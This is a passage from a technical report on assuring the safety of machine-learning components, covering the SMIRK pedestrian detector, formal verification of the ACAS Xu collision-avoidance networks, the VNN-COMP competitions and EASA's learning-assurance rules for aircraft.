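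Each problem needs a different response. Outside the ODD, the car should hand over to the driver or stop safely. For the rare sign, the developers need more data, and for the sign the model failed to learn, they need a better model. SMIRK's construction worker is like the rare sign, since the ODD includes him but the training data doesn't, yet the cage handles him the same way as a cube.

The unlearned sign also shows why a detector like SMIRK's cannot catch every failure. The detector compares an input with the training data. Because that data contains the sign, the detector raises no alarm, even though the model gets the image wrong.

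Faults elsewhere in the system can also produce unfamiliar inputs. Hodge and colleagues mention a camera mounting that works loose and vibrates, and software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. They want the system monitored for as long as it is in service, with a log of every event that contradicts an assumption in the safety case and a plan for responding to such events. Hospitals need similar drift monitoring for sepsis alerts, but a car may have to respond within a second.

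### A safety case written by its own authors

SMIRK's safety case starts from the claim that the pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements throughout the ODD. It divides this claim into smaller ones about the requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and supports them with 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. Readers can find the construction worker only because they can trace each claim to a test report or a code change.

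All the evidence for SMIRK comes from one simulator. The verification set has 208,884 images, but they come from about 1,900 short clips that show only three human figures, and little in the background varies except the clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this particularly weakens the evidence on false detections, because the simulated world contains only what someone puts in it. The detector has never processed an image of a road sign, a dog or a bush. The simulated radar also returns the same echo for every pedestrian and a second echo for every shape, and they accept that more realistic echoes might have changed the results of the system tests.

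The project that built SMIRK also evaluated it. Infotiv's verification was independent of the model's developers but part of the same project, and the paper's first three authors decided in a meeting that SMIRK had passed two of the tests against its safety requirements. Company partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. The team admits that this threatens the study's validity. It also weakens the process evidence, which depends on knowing who checked each item.

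Starting a safety argument from the claim that "the system is safe" encourages its writers to look for supporting evidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), warns that a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. SMIRK's team did look, and it logged errors involving partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and close-range images. Yet it concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, although two results in its own tables contradict this. A reviewer assigned to argue that SMIRK is unsafe would probably have started with the slice where misses rose from 54 to 2,600.

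### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 was still a draft while the team was building SMIRK, and was published as a standard in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera and program fail to recognise a person. Developers analyse the risks, look for conditions that could trigger a failure, and modify the system where the risk is too high. They then verify the system in known hazardous scenarios and validate it by searching for unknown ones. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

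SMIRK is much stronger on known scenarios than on unknown ones. Its tests follow a planned grid, and the random changes of up to 10% stay close to it. Borg and colleagues leave programs that search for failures to future work.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued faster than a full ISO standard. ISO 21448 also began as one, in 2019. Such standards state what a safety case must provide, but leave each company to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A developer who follows them still has to decide, for instance, whether missing 3.2% of pedestrians is acceptable when one man accounts for most of the misses.

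### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

AMLAS assumes that a model learns from a fixed collection of examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, and its actions determine what it encounters next, so there is no fixed collection to inspect or divide. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the process as AMLAS-RL. In its third stage, plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets, and an independent team writes the verification plan.

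The four properties of good data also apply to the simulator in which the program learns. The simulator must imitate real physics accurately, cover the whole operating environment and supply the kind of input the real sensors will provide. Balance requires the program to explore widely and return to situations where it needs more practice.

The requirements also have to describe whole journeys, because one turn of a wheel is seldom safe or unsafe in itself, whereas a tester can mark a single image right or wrong. Imrie and colleagues use a simulated delivery vehicle that must cross an area with hazardous zones and an obstacle before its energy runs out. It must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in the hazardous zones. A third requirement limits collisions, but its wording, that the vehicle will not collide "with probability of 0.1", leaves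 it unclear whether 0.1 is the highest acceptable probability of a collision.

The limit of 20 time steps in the zones is stated without a probability. A single journey with 21 steps there would violate it, and successful journeys, however many, couldn't prove that the vehicle will always meet it. Testers would need either a tolerated failure rate, as in the requirement to reach the goal, or a mathematical proof.

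## ACAS Xu: checking an aircraft collision-avoidance network against formal properties

The standard test case for mathematical proofs about neural networks is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The system issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

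### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu modeled an encounter as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes and computed in advance the best advisory for each point on a grid of situations. The resulting table takes up over 2 GB, which is a problem for certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2018) describes neural networks that approximate the table in a thousandth of the space.

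The system has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select one of 45 networks. The other five go into that network: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, and all 45 together fit into 3 MB.

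These developers had a table of right answers, which the developers of SMIRK and the sepsis model lacked. But the table gives answers only at its grid points, and a network may give bad advice between them. Because the network has so few inputs, all physical quantities, engineers can also write requirements directly. Limits on distance and direction can describe "an intruder straight ahead, under 1,800 feet away", whereas no one can write limits on pixel values that pick out every picture of a stop sign.

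### One property as a formula

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for the networks. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the system must not report clear of conflict. Write ρ for the distance in feet, θ for the intruder's direction and ψ for its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading, and v for the speeds in feet per second. With s for the score, the property is:

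If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(intruder) ≥ 960,

then s(clear of conflict) > min{s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)}

The first line is the robustness requirement and the second is the functional requirement. The tolerated failure rate is zero, so a single bad input in the region refutes the property.

The formula is exact enough that its gaps are also easy to find. Headings run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 covers intruders slightly off a head-on course to one side but not to the other. The aircraft in this region are also too close for the advice to help. Two aircraft 1,800 feet apart at the same altitude, closing at about 1,940 feet per second, will be within 500 feet of each other in 0.7 seconds. No permitted turn can prevent that, so a network could meet the property by giving sensible advice and still not avert the collision.

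### How the solver works

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property for every input in the region, including those between the table's grid points.

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could easily handle the weighted sums alone. But each ReLU has two cases, so 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

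Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by postponing the choice. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them be inconsistent temporarily, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same ReLU five times. It also narrows the range of each variable as it goes, which often shows that only one case is possible for a ReLU. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

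### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

Katz and colleagues use this network as their example. They say its output always equals its input, but by their equations the output is the absolute value of the input. The two are the same for the inputs they consider, which lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 0.5 for every x from 0 to 1. The solver looks for a case where y is at least 0.5:

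1. It starts with every variable at 0. Since y is too low, it raises y to 0.5.
2. Now y no longer equals a + b, so it raises a to 0.5.
3. The first neuron's output is now 0.5 but its input is still 0, so it raises that input to 0.5.
4. That input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0.

All the equations now hold. The solver has found the counterexample x = 0.5 without splitting into cases.

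Now suppose the requirement is that y stays below 1.2 for every x from −1 to 1. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone would allow y to reach 2. The solver therefore splits the first neuron into two cases, which also settle the second neuron. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0, so y equals x and is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0, so y equals −x and is at most 1. y is below 1.2 in both cases, which proves the requirement.

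### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The ten properties gave 171 checks, because some applied to many networks and others to only one:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
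| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A specified advisory in a specified region | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
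| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 |

The 35 failures of property 2 came from a fault in the requirement. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable. The failure of property 8 was a real fault, because the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

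The properties cover very different shares of the input range. Property 7 applies to every distance, direction, heading and speed that its network accepts, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of a network's input range by volume, so its 42 proofs leave nearly all of that range unchecked.

### From good advice to avoided collisions

The ten properties are component properties, since each concerns the output of one network at one moment. The system requirement, that the aircraft do not collide, also depends on how the aircraft responds, where the intruder goes and what the system advises in the following seconds. Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the motion of both aircraft.

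Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether an encounter that begins outside the system's range of 60,760 feet could end in a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

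They worked backwards from collisions. They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid and divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft would have been one second earlier under a given advisory, then ran the network to see if it would have issued that advisory there. If so, they went back another second. A group was safe if every path ended before reaching the edge of the system's range. If a path reached that edge, they replayed the encounter without rounding to see whether the collision still happened.

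The search usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as θ jumped from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

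In simulations, Julian found that the network made the collision-avoidance system safer. That is compatible with these results, because a system can prevent many collisions and still cause a few others. Random simulation is also poor at finding these exceptions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. Batches averaged 17 collisions when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, so most of those batches contained none.

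They did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h. The proof took 32 minutes. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. The operational design domain (ODD) would therefore have to include a minimum speed, and few operators could accept one above an airliner's usual cruising speed.

Even this proof could miss a collision, because it checks the separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second pass through the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, which could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran noted that established methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

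Meeting the component properties is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the system requirement. Nearly every network that Reluplex checked against property 2 violated it harmlessly, and a network that met all ten properties could still steer an aircraft into a collision.

### Falling back to the table

Engineers can keep a network with known faults if a conventional controller takes over in the regions where the network is unreliable. At run time, a few lines of ordinary code compare the measurements with a list of these regions and select the controller. This is easier to verify than SMIRK's safety cage, which has to detect unfamiliar images. Sensor errors can still put an encounter on the wrong side of a boundary, so the regions need a margin.

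For ACAS Xu, the natural fallback is the original table. To cover the failure of property 8, engineers would need only the part of the table for that region, about 0.1% of one network's input range. This part would take up about 50 KB if the table's entries were spread evenly. Using the table wherever the network is unproved would require keeping nearly all of the 2 GB, because the ten properties cover so little of most networks' input range.

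Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Engineers could therefore run it once for every grid cell, compare its advice with the original table's, and store the table's answer only where the two differ. The memory saved compared with storing the full table would depend on how often they differ.

A fallback to the table can correct only the faults that the networks introduced. If the table covers the same range as the networks, the slow aircraft that turned as soon as it could would probably still collide. Switching controllers mid-encounter could also produce contradictory advice, such as a left turn from the network followed by a right turn from the table. The team would therefore have to repeat the closed-loop check on the combined system.

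### Rounding error

Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after almost every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the program on the aircraft.

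Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this happens in practice. They found inputs to a trained network that violated robustness properties that a complete verifier had reported as proven. A complete verifier should eventually prove or refute any property it can express. They also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier, which may fail to decide whether a property holds, to give wrong results.

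The solver, Reluplex, also rounds numbers in its calculations. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them. Rounding affects proofs more than refutations, because a reader has to trust the solver for a proof but can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

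### The 2026 competition

Developers of these solvers compare them in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 11 teams with 13 tools.

Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, which test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. They found that the property holds in 139 problems and fails in 47. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas Reluplex had needed about 50 hours to prove property 6 for a single network.

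The organisers also tightened the rules on rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct even if one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if its input lay exactly within the stated region and a fixed reference program confirmed the violation with no tolerance.

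Mistakes are still common. Across the main set of problems, the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner, α,β-CROWN. They recorded none for second-placed Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant. A clean record is limited evidence of correctness because most problems have no known answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, an idea Katz and colleagues raised in 2017.

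The solvers can handle networks larger than those of ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 parameters each. Seven tools solved all 62 problems on networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts and have up to 262,000 parameters. Image classifiers are harder to verify. The competition winner settled 38 of 60 problems about bounded pixel changes, which the organisers had selected to cover a range of difficulty. In a broader test with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems, and on 14% for the worst of the six networks. Each of these proofs covers small changes to one image, while an ACAS Xu proof covers a whole region of encounters.

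One set of problems allows the same solvers to check closed-loop requirements. Each problem combines a controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety certificate, which marks certain states as safe, into a single network. The solver then checks that the marked states meet the safety limits and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. These problems are small, with two to six state variables and networks of at most about 4,000 parameters, whereas a closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu has to follow an encounter as the system switches among 45 larger networks.

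## European aviation rules: learning assurance for certified aircraft systems

Engineers wrote exact properties for ACAS Xu, but they cannot do this for a network that finds a runway in a camera image. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment in the EU, is preparing rules for such networks based on an approach called learning assurance. Under this approach, developers control and document how they specify the task, gather data, train the model and test it, and they measure the model at several stages.

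Learning assurance came out of a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up (Aviation Week, *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*). Daedalean applied it to a visual landing guidance system in that study and to a detector of other air traffic in a second (Aviation Week, *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*). EASA later included the landing system among the use cases in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of the concept paper in which it tells applicants, ahead of any binding rules, what it expects to require.

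### The W-shaped process

EASA replaces the V-shaped process of conventional development with a W-shaped one. In the first V of the W, engineers go from requirements through data to training, then back up to verify the trained model. In the second, they turn that model into a program for the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024), in *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, place ordinary aviation processes around the W. The ordinary processes still govern the aircraft system as a whole, and learning assurance applies only to the learned part.

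Here are the steps for a landing system that marks the four corners of the runway in each image. The figures are invented.

| Step | Work on the landing system |
|---|---|
| Requirements and operational design domain (ODD) | State that each corner must be within 3 pixels of its true place in 99% of images, and list the conditions in which this must hold |
| Data management | Record approaches across the ODD, mark the corners by hand, check the marks, and divide the approaches into training, validation and test sets |
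| Learning process management | Choose the network design, the training method and the scores that the model must reach |
| Training | Fit the network and select one version using the validation set |
| Learning process verification | Measure the chosen version on the test set, including images with glare or a dirty lens |
| Implementation | Convert the model to run on the flight computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Repeat the measurements on the flight computer, with the real camera |
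| Independent data and learning verification | Have other people check the data and the learning results |
| Requirements verification | Test the complete landing system against its original requirements |

The first step is difficult because the same pixel error corresponds to different distances on the ground depending on its direction. Suppose each pixel covers 0.03° and the aircraft is 3 km from the runway on a standard 3° descent. A one-pixel error moves a corner about 1.6 metres if it is sideways, but about 30 metres along the runway if it is up or down, because the camera sees the ground at such a shallow angle. A limit of 3 pixels in any direction therefore allows errors of nearly 5 metres across the runway and about 90 metres along it. The engineers have to start from the position error that a landing can tolerate and derive a separate pixel limit for each direction. The people who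 mark the corners must also be more precise than the tighter limit, because otherwise the test will measure their mistakes.

In the second step, the team has to keep each approach in a single set, for the same reason that SMIRK's developers did not split their video frames at random. Even then, the test will contain only runways that the network has trained on. To claim that the system works at unfamiliar airports, the team has to reserve some runways entirely for the test.

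The second V exists because the trained model and the program on the aircraft, called the inference model, can give different answers. Developers often store a network's numbers less precisely to save memory, and this rounding can slightly shift the corners it predicts. A model that met the 3-pixel limit on a workstation may exceed it on the flight computer. Galibert and colleagues say that the team may have to return to the design if performance drops sharply at this stage. Later changes to the aircraft system can also add requirements for the model, and the team must then repeat its earlier checks.

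Independent verification comes after the developers have made their choices, and it is useful only if the verifiers can still reject the data. SMIRK also had an independent team, but that team tested on the same simulated scenarios as the developers.

### How the ODD stands in for tracing behaviour to code

Aviation regulators and standards bodies accept that tracing requirements to code breaks down for learned systems. SAE International and EUROCAE, which are writing an industry standard for such systems, describe this gap in a presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), as does EASA (2026) in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators.

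Instead of tracing each line of code to a requirement, EASA uses a declared set of conditions at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the learned part in finer detail. The latest issue of EASA's concept paper calls this pair a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's essay on its opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026). For an output of the landing system, the inspector asks whether the aircraft was inside the declared conditions and whether the team had data and test results for them.

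For example, the ODD might allow the sun to be as low as 5° above the horizon. An inspector can trace this entry to the recordings made with the sun between 5° and 10°, to the error rate on those images, and to a check on the aircraft that switches off the guidance when the sun is below 5°. If there are no such recordings, the inspector will see the gap. But the inspector still can't explain why the network put a corner where it did in any one image. Two networks with the same records may also behave differently in conditions that the ODD doesn't list, and checking the listed entries won't show that those conditions are missing.

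### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

A team can derive an ODD from existing recordings. The simplest method, taking the lowest and highest recorded value of each condition, gives a misleading result when conditions depend on one another. Suppose every recorded approach was between 1 and 5 km from the runway, on a descent of between 2.5° and 3.5°. The heights then range from about 44 to 306 metres. An ODD defined by the ranges of distance and height would include an aircraft 5 km away at a height of 44 metres, on a descent of half a degree. Only a fifth of the combinations of distance and height in this ODD fall within the recorded descents.

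A better method compares a new situation with the recorded ones across all conditions at once, and accepts it only if enough recordings are close. The team has to choose what counts as close. A strict limit excludes situations between recordings where the system would probably work, while a loose one again accepts combinations of conditions that nobody flew. Recordings that the team kept aside can help set the limit, because most new approaches of the intended kind should fall inside the derived ODD.

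An ODD derived from the data describes the conditions in that data, which may differ from those the aircraft has to fly in. If the team recorded only in summer, snow will be missing from both the data and the ODD, so comparing the two will not reveal the gap. The team has to compare the ODD with a list of conditions that pilots and operators wrote without looking at the data. For any difference, the team then decides whether to record more approaches or forbid the system's use in those conditions.

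### How many images pin down an error rate

Once the ODD and test set exist, the team needs to know how closely the measured error rate matches the true one. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the gap between a model's error rate on a sample and its error rate on all future data from the same source.

For a single fixed model, the team can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Count an image as an error if any corner is outside the limit. Write R for the true error rate, r for the rate on n independent test images, ε for the largest acceptable gap and δ for the acceptable chance of a larger one. Then:

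probability that r and R differ by ε or more ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

To estimate the error rate to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, the team sets ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.001. The numerator is then 7.60 and the denominator is 0.0002, so the team needs 38,005 images. If the model gets 2% of them wrong, the true error rate is between 1% and 3%, with 99.9% confidence.

This is far more than the 688 images that would show an error rate below 1% with the same confidence if the model made no errors on them. Hoeffding's inequality requires more images because it holds for any error rate and any number of observed errors. Estimating the error rate to within 0.001 instead of 0.01 takes 100 times as many images, or 3.8 million.

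As with the stop signs, all the frames from one approach count as roughly one trial, so an aircraft flying ten approaches a day would need more than ten years to complete 38,005 trials.

### Why bounds over all trainable models are so loose

Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the team fixed the model before opening the test set. It doesn't apply to the training data, because training looks for a model that fits those particular images. To turn a training score into a guarantee, the bound has to hold for every model that training could have produced. If there are M of them, the chance that at least one matches the sample by luck is at most M times the chance for one, which gives:

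n ≥ ln(2M/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

A network that stores each adjustable number in 32 bits has 2³² possible values for each, so M grows enormously with the size of the network:

| Models that the bound must cover | Independent images needed |
|---|---|
| One fixed model | 38,005 |
| 100 finished candidates, with the best one chosen on the test set | About 61,000 |
| Every setting of a network with 13,000 adjustable numbers, the size of an ACAS Xu network | 1.4 billion |
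| Every setting of a network with 7.5 million, the size of SMIRK's detector | 830 billion |

With only 38,005 training images, the bound for the smallest of these networks limits the difference between the two error rates to 1.95. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is valid but gives no information. It is this loose because it has to hold for every possible model, including vast numbers that training would never choose. Bounds that take account of the network's structure or the model that training found can be much tighter.

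Developers would still like a useful bound of this kind, because they could use it to calculate in advance how much training data they need, and they would not have to set aside data for a separate test. They can use a bound for one fixed model only to evaluate a model they already have.

Both kinds of bound assume that the data in service comes from the same source as the sample, with the same mix of conditions. Suppose the landing system fails in 1% of images in clear air and 20% in haze. If 5% of the test images show haze, the overall error rate is 1.95%. In a region where 30% of images show haze, the rate would be 6.7%. Haze is inside the ODD in both cases, but the second rate is well outside the bound's margin of 0.01. An ODD that lists only ranges is therefore not enough to support a bound. The team also needs to state how often each condition occurs, or establish a separate bound for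 haze using 38,005 hazy images.

### What the MLEAP project found

Galibert and colleagues spent two years looking for methods that applicants could use in the W-shaped process. EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project from Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells software for analysing neural networks. They worked on three applications:

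| Application | Goal |
|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' instructions | No more than 10% of words wrong, whatever the noise, accent or speed of speech |
| Finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu | A network that reproduces the lookup tables completely |

Data was the least developed area. The team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete (covers all conditions) and representative (contains them in realistic proportions). Almost no tools exist for measuring either property. General measures, such as the similarity between samples, gave useful hints, but no method isolated even a few of the factors. All the methods needed expert interpretation, and those for speech data gave no helpful results.

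The two properties also conflict. A network may need extra examples of a rare condition to learn it, but adding them makes the dataset's proportions unrealistic. Galibert and colleagues want the ODD to state how the developer has resolved this conflict. In the haze example, the team could train on any number of hazy images, as long as the test set kept the proportions the aircraft will meet or the team corrected the score for the difference.

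Galibert and colleagues found that some generalisation bounds gave precise results for moderately sized networks, but the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. They warn that some measures of a network's complexity got worse as generalisation improved. For ACAS Xu, they tried two remedies for training data in which some answers are much rarer than others, and neither clearly improved generalisation. They recommend using statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors in addition to the bounds, so a developer of a large vision network still has to rely on a good test set.

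They also ask what 95% accuracy means to an operator if nobody has examined the other 5%. For the transcription goal, if one word in ten is wrong and errors are independent, a ten-word instruction comes through intact only 35% of the time. The word error rate also counts a wrong word in a greeting the same as a wrong digit in an altitude, though only the second could be dangerous.

Galibert and colleagues found that formal proofs of robustness mostly cover only small changes to one example at a time, except in networks with as few input variables as those of ACAS Xu. They recommend combining proofs with statistical testing and, for less critical functions, field trials. This advice is sound, though Numalis has a commercial interest in the formal methods that the project assessed. Combining methods also can't fill every gap, because local proofs for ten thousand images and a good average test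 score would still be little evidence about a kind of runway missing from both those images and the test data.

According to EASA (2024), the project's findings will support both its own rulemaking and its work on the industry standard.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA has no binding requirements for learned systems yet. It published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them. EASA plans to extend it to other techniques, including generative AI. A second proposal will fit the general requirements into the rules for particular fields, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. The consultation on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to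 the comments.

The concept paper is ahead of the proposal. EASA (2026) released the paper's Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the person may supervise from a distance or be absent.

Large language models are within its scope. According to the essay by mefby, EASA would allow off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function is, if their performance is carefully evaluated. The limits make sense, because an airline that buys a finished language model can't do the first half of the W. The airline didn't choose the training data and usually can't inspect it, so it has to rely on tests of the finished model. It would also struggle to write an ODD for a system that accepts any sentence, though it could narrow the task, for example to suggesting which maintenance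 reports an engineer should read first.

The industry standard, which SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are writing together as ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. In August 2025, when the first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments, they planned to publish it in June 2026. In October 2026, the EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The group expects to publish supporting information and worked examples in mid-2027.

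The first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to development assurance level C. Aviation assigns these levels by the harm that a failure could do, from A, the most severe, to E. Level C is for failures that noticeably reduce safety margins but are unlikely to cause a crash. Daedalean's roadmap planned level C for landing guidance that advises a pilot and level B for a version that lands the aircraft itself in an emergency, so the standard could cover a network in the first role but not the same network in the second.

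### Whether any learned system has a certificate

Until the rules are final, EASA can set conditions for a single project in a document known as a certification review item. It has issued one for Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft. Daedalean originally expected the detector and the landing guidance to be certified in 2023. By June 2025, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had completed two of four planned audits of the detector, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) gave the end of that year as the new date. In October 2025, AOPA, the association of US aircraft owners and pilots, still described PilotEye, the version for aeroplanes, as going through certification.

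Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system that warns pilots when they risk running off the end of a runway might be approved before one that detects traffic. EASA's September 2026 paper lists its guidance, proposals and research on AI but mentions no certified learned system. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the paper is about rules rather than products, but it suggests that other regulators don't yet have a finished European approval to study.

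### The link to the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree throughout their life. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so a developer can't test a landing system against it directly.

The requirement takes effect in aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference for the task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, cite both that article and the part of the Act that contains Article 15. The developer of a landing system will therefore have to satisfy EASA's version of "appropriate", with an ODD, a test set and a chosen threshold.

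An amending law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives EASA more time to align its rules with the Act, but aircraft developers still depend mainly on when EASA finishes those rules.

### Does following the process show that the product is safe?

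A developer can complete every step of the W-shaped process and still have an unsafe landing system. SMIRK's developers followed a comparable process in full, yet claimed in their safety case that the system met requirements it had failed. An auditor might have caught those errors by comparing documents. But comparing documents would not reveal that everyone involved had forgotten about snow, because the requirements, data and tests would still agree with one another.

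Conventional flight software has the same weakness in principle. Regulators approve it largely on process evidence and don't ask for an estimate of how often it will fail. They have good reason to accept this, because each line of code traces to a requirement and software developed this way has been in service for decades. Learned systems lack both this traceability and this service record. A US government report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, likewise describes uncertainty about how to certify them confidently.

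SAE International and EUROCAE answer that their standard limits the harm a mistake could do. Engineers must still analyse the hazards of the whole system, and they can't use the standard if that analysis calls for more than level C. The model can't change after approval. The standard also takes a performance-based approach, in which safety means reaching set thresholds with an accepted rate of error, so developers must produce measurements as well as records.

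Some engineers argue that it shouldn't matter how a feature is built. Ford, an industry figure quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on system safety. He argues that a pilot cares only that the feature works and gives a warning if it fails.

This answer is good where testing can settle the question, but aviation came to rely on evidence about the development process largely because testing often can't. For large aeroplanes, regulators tolerate a level C failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight.

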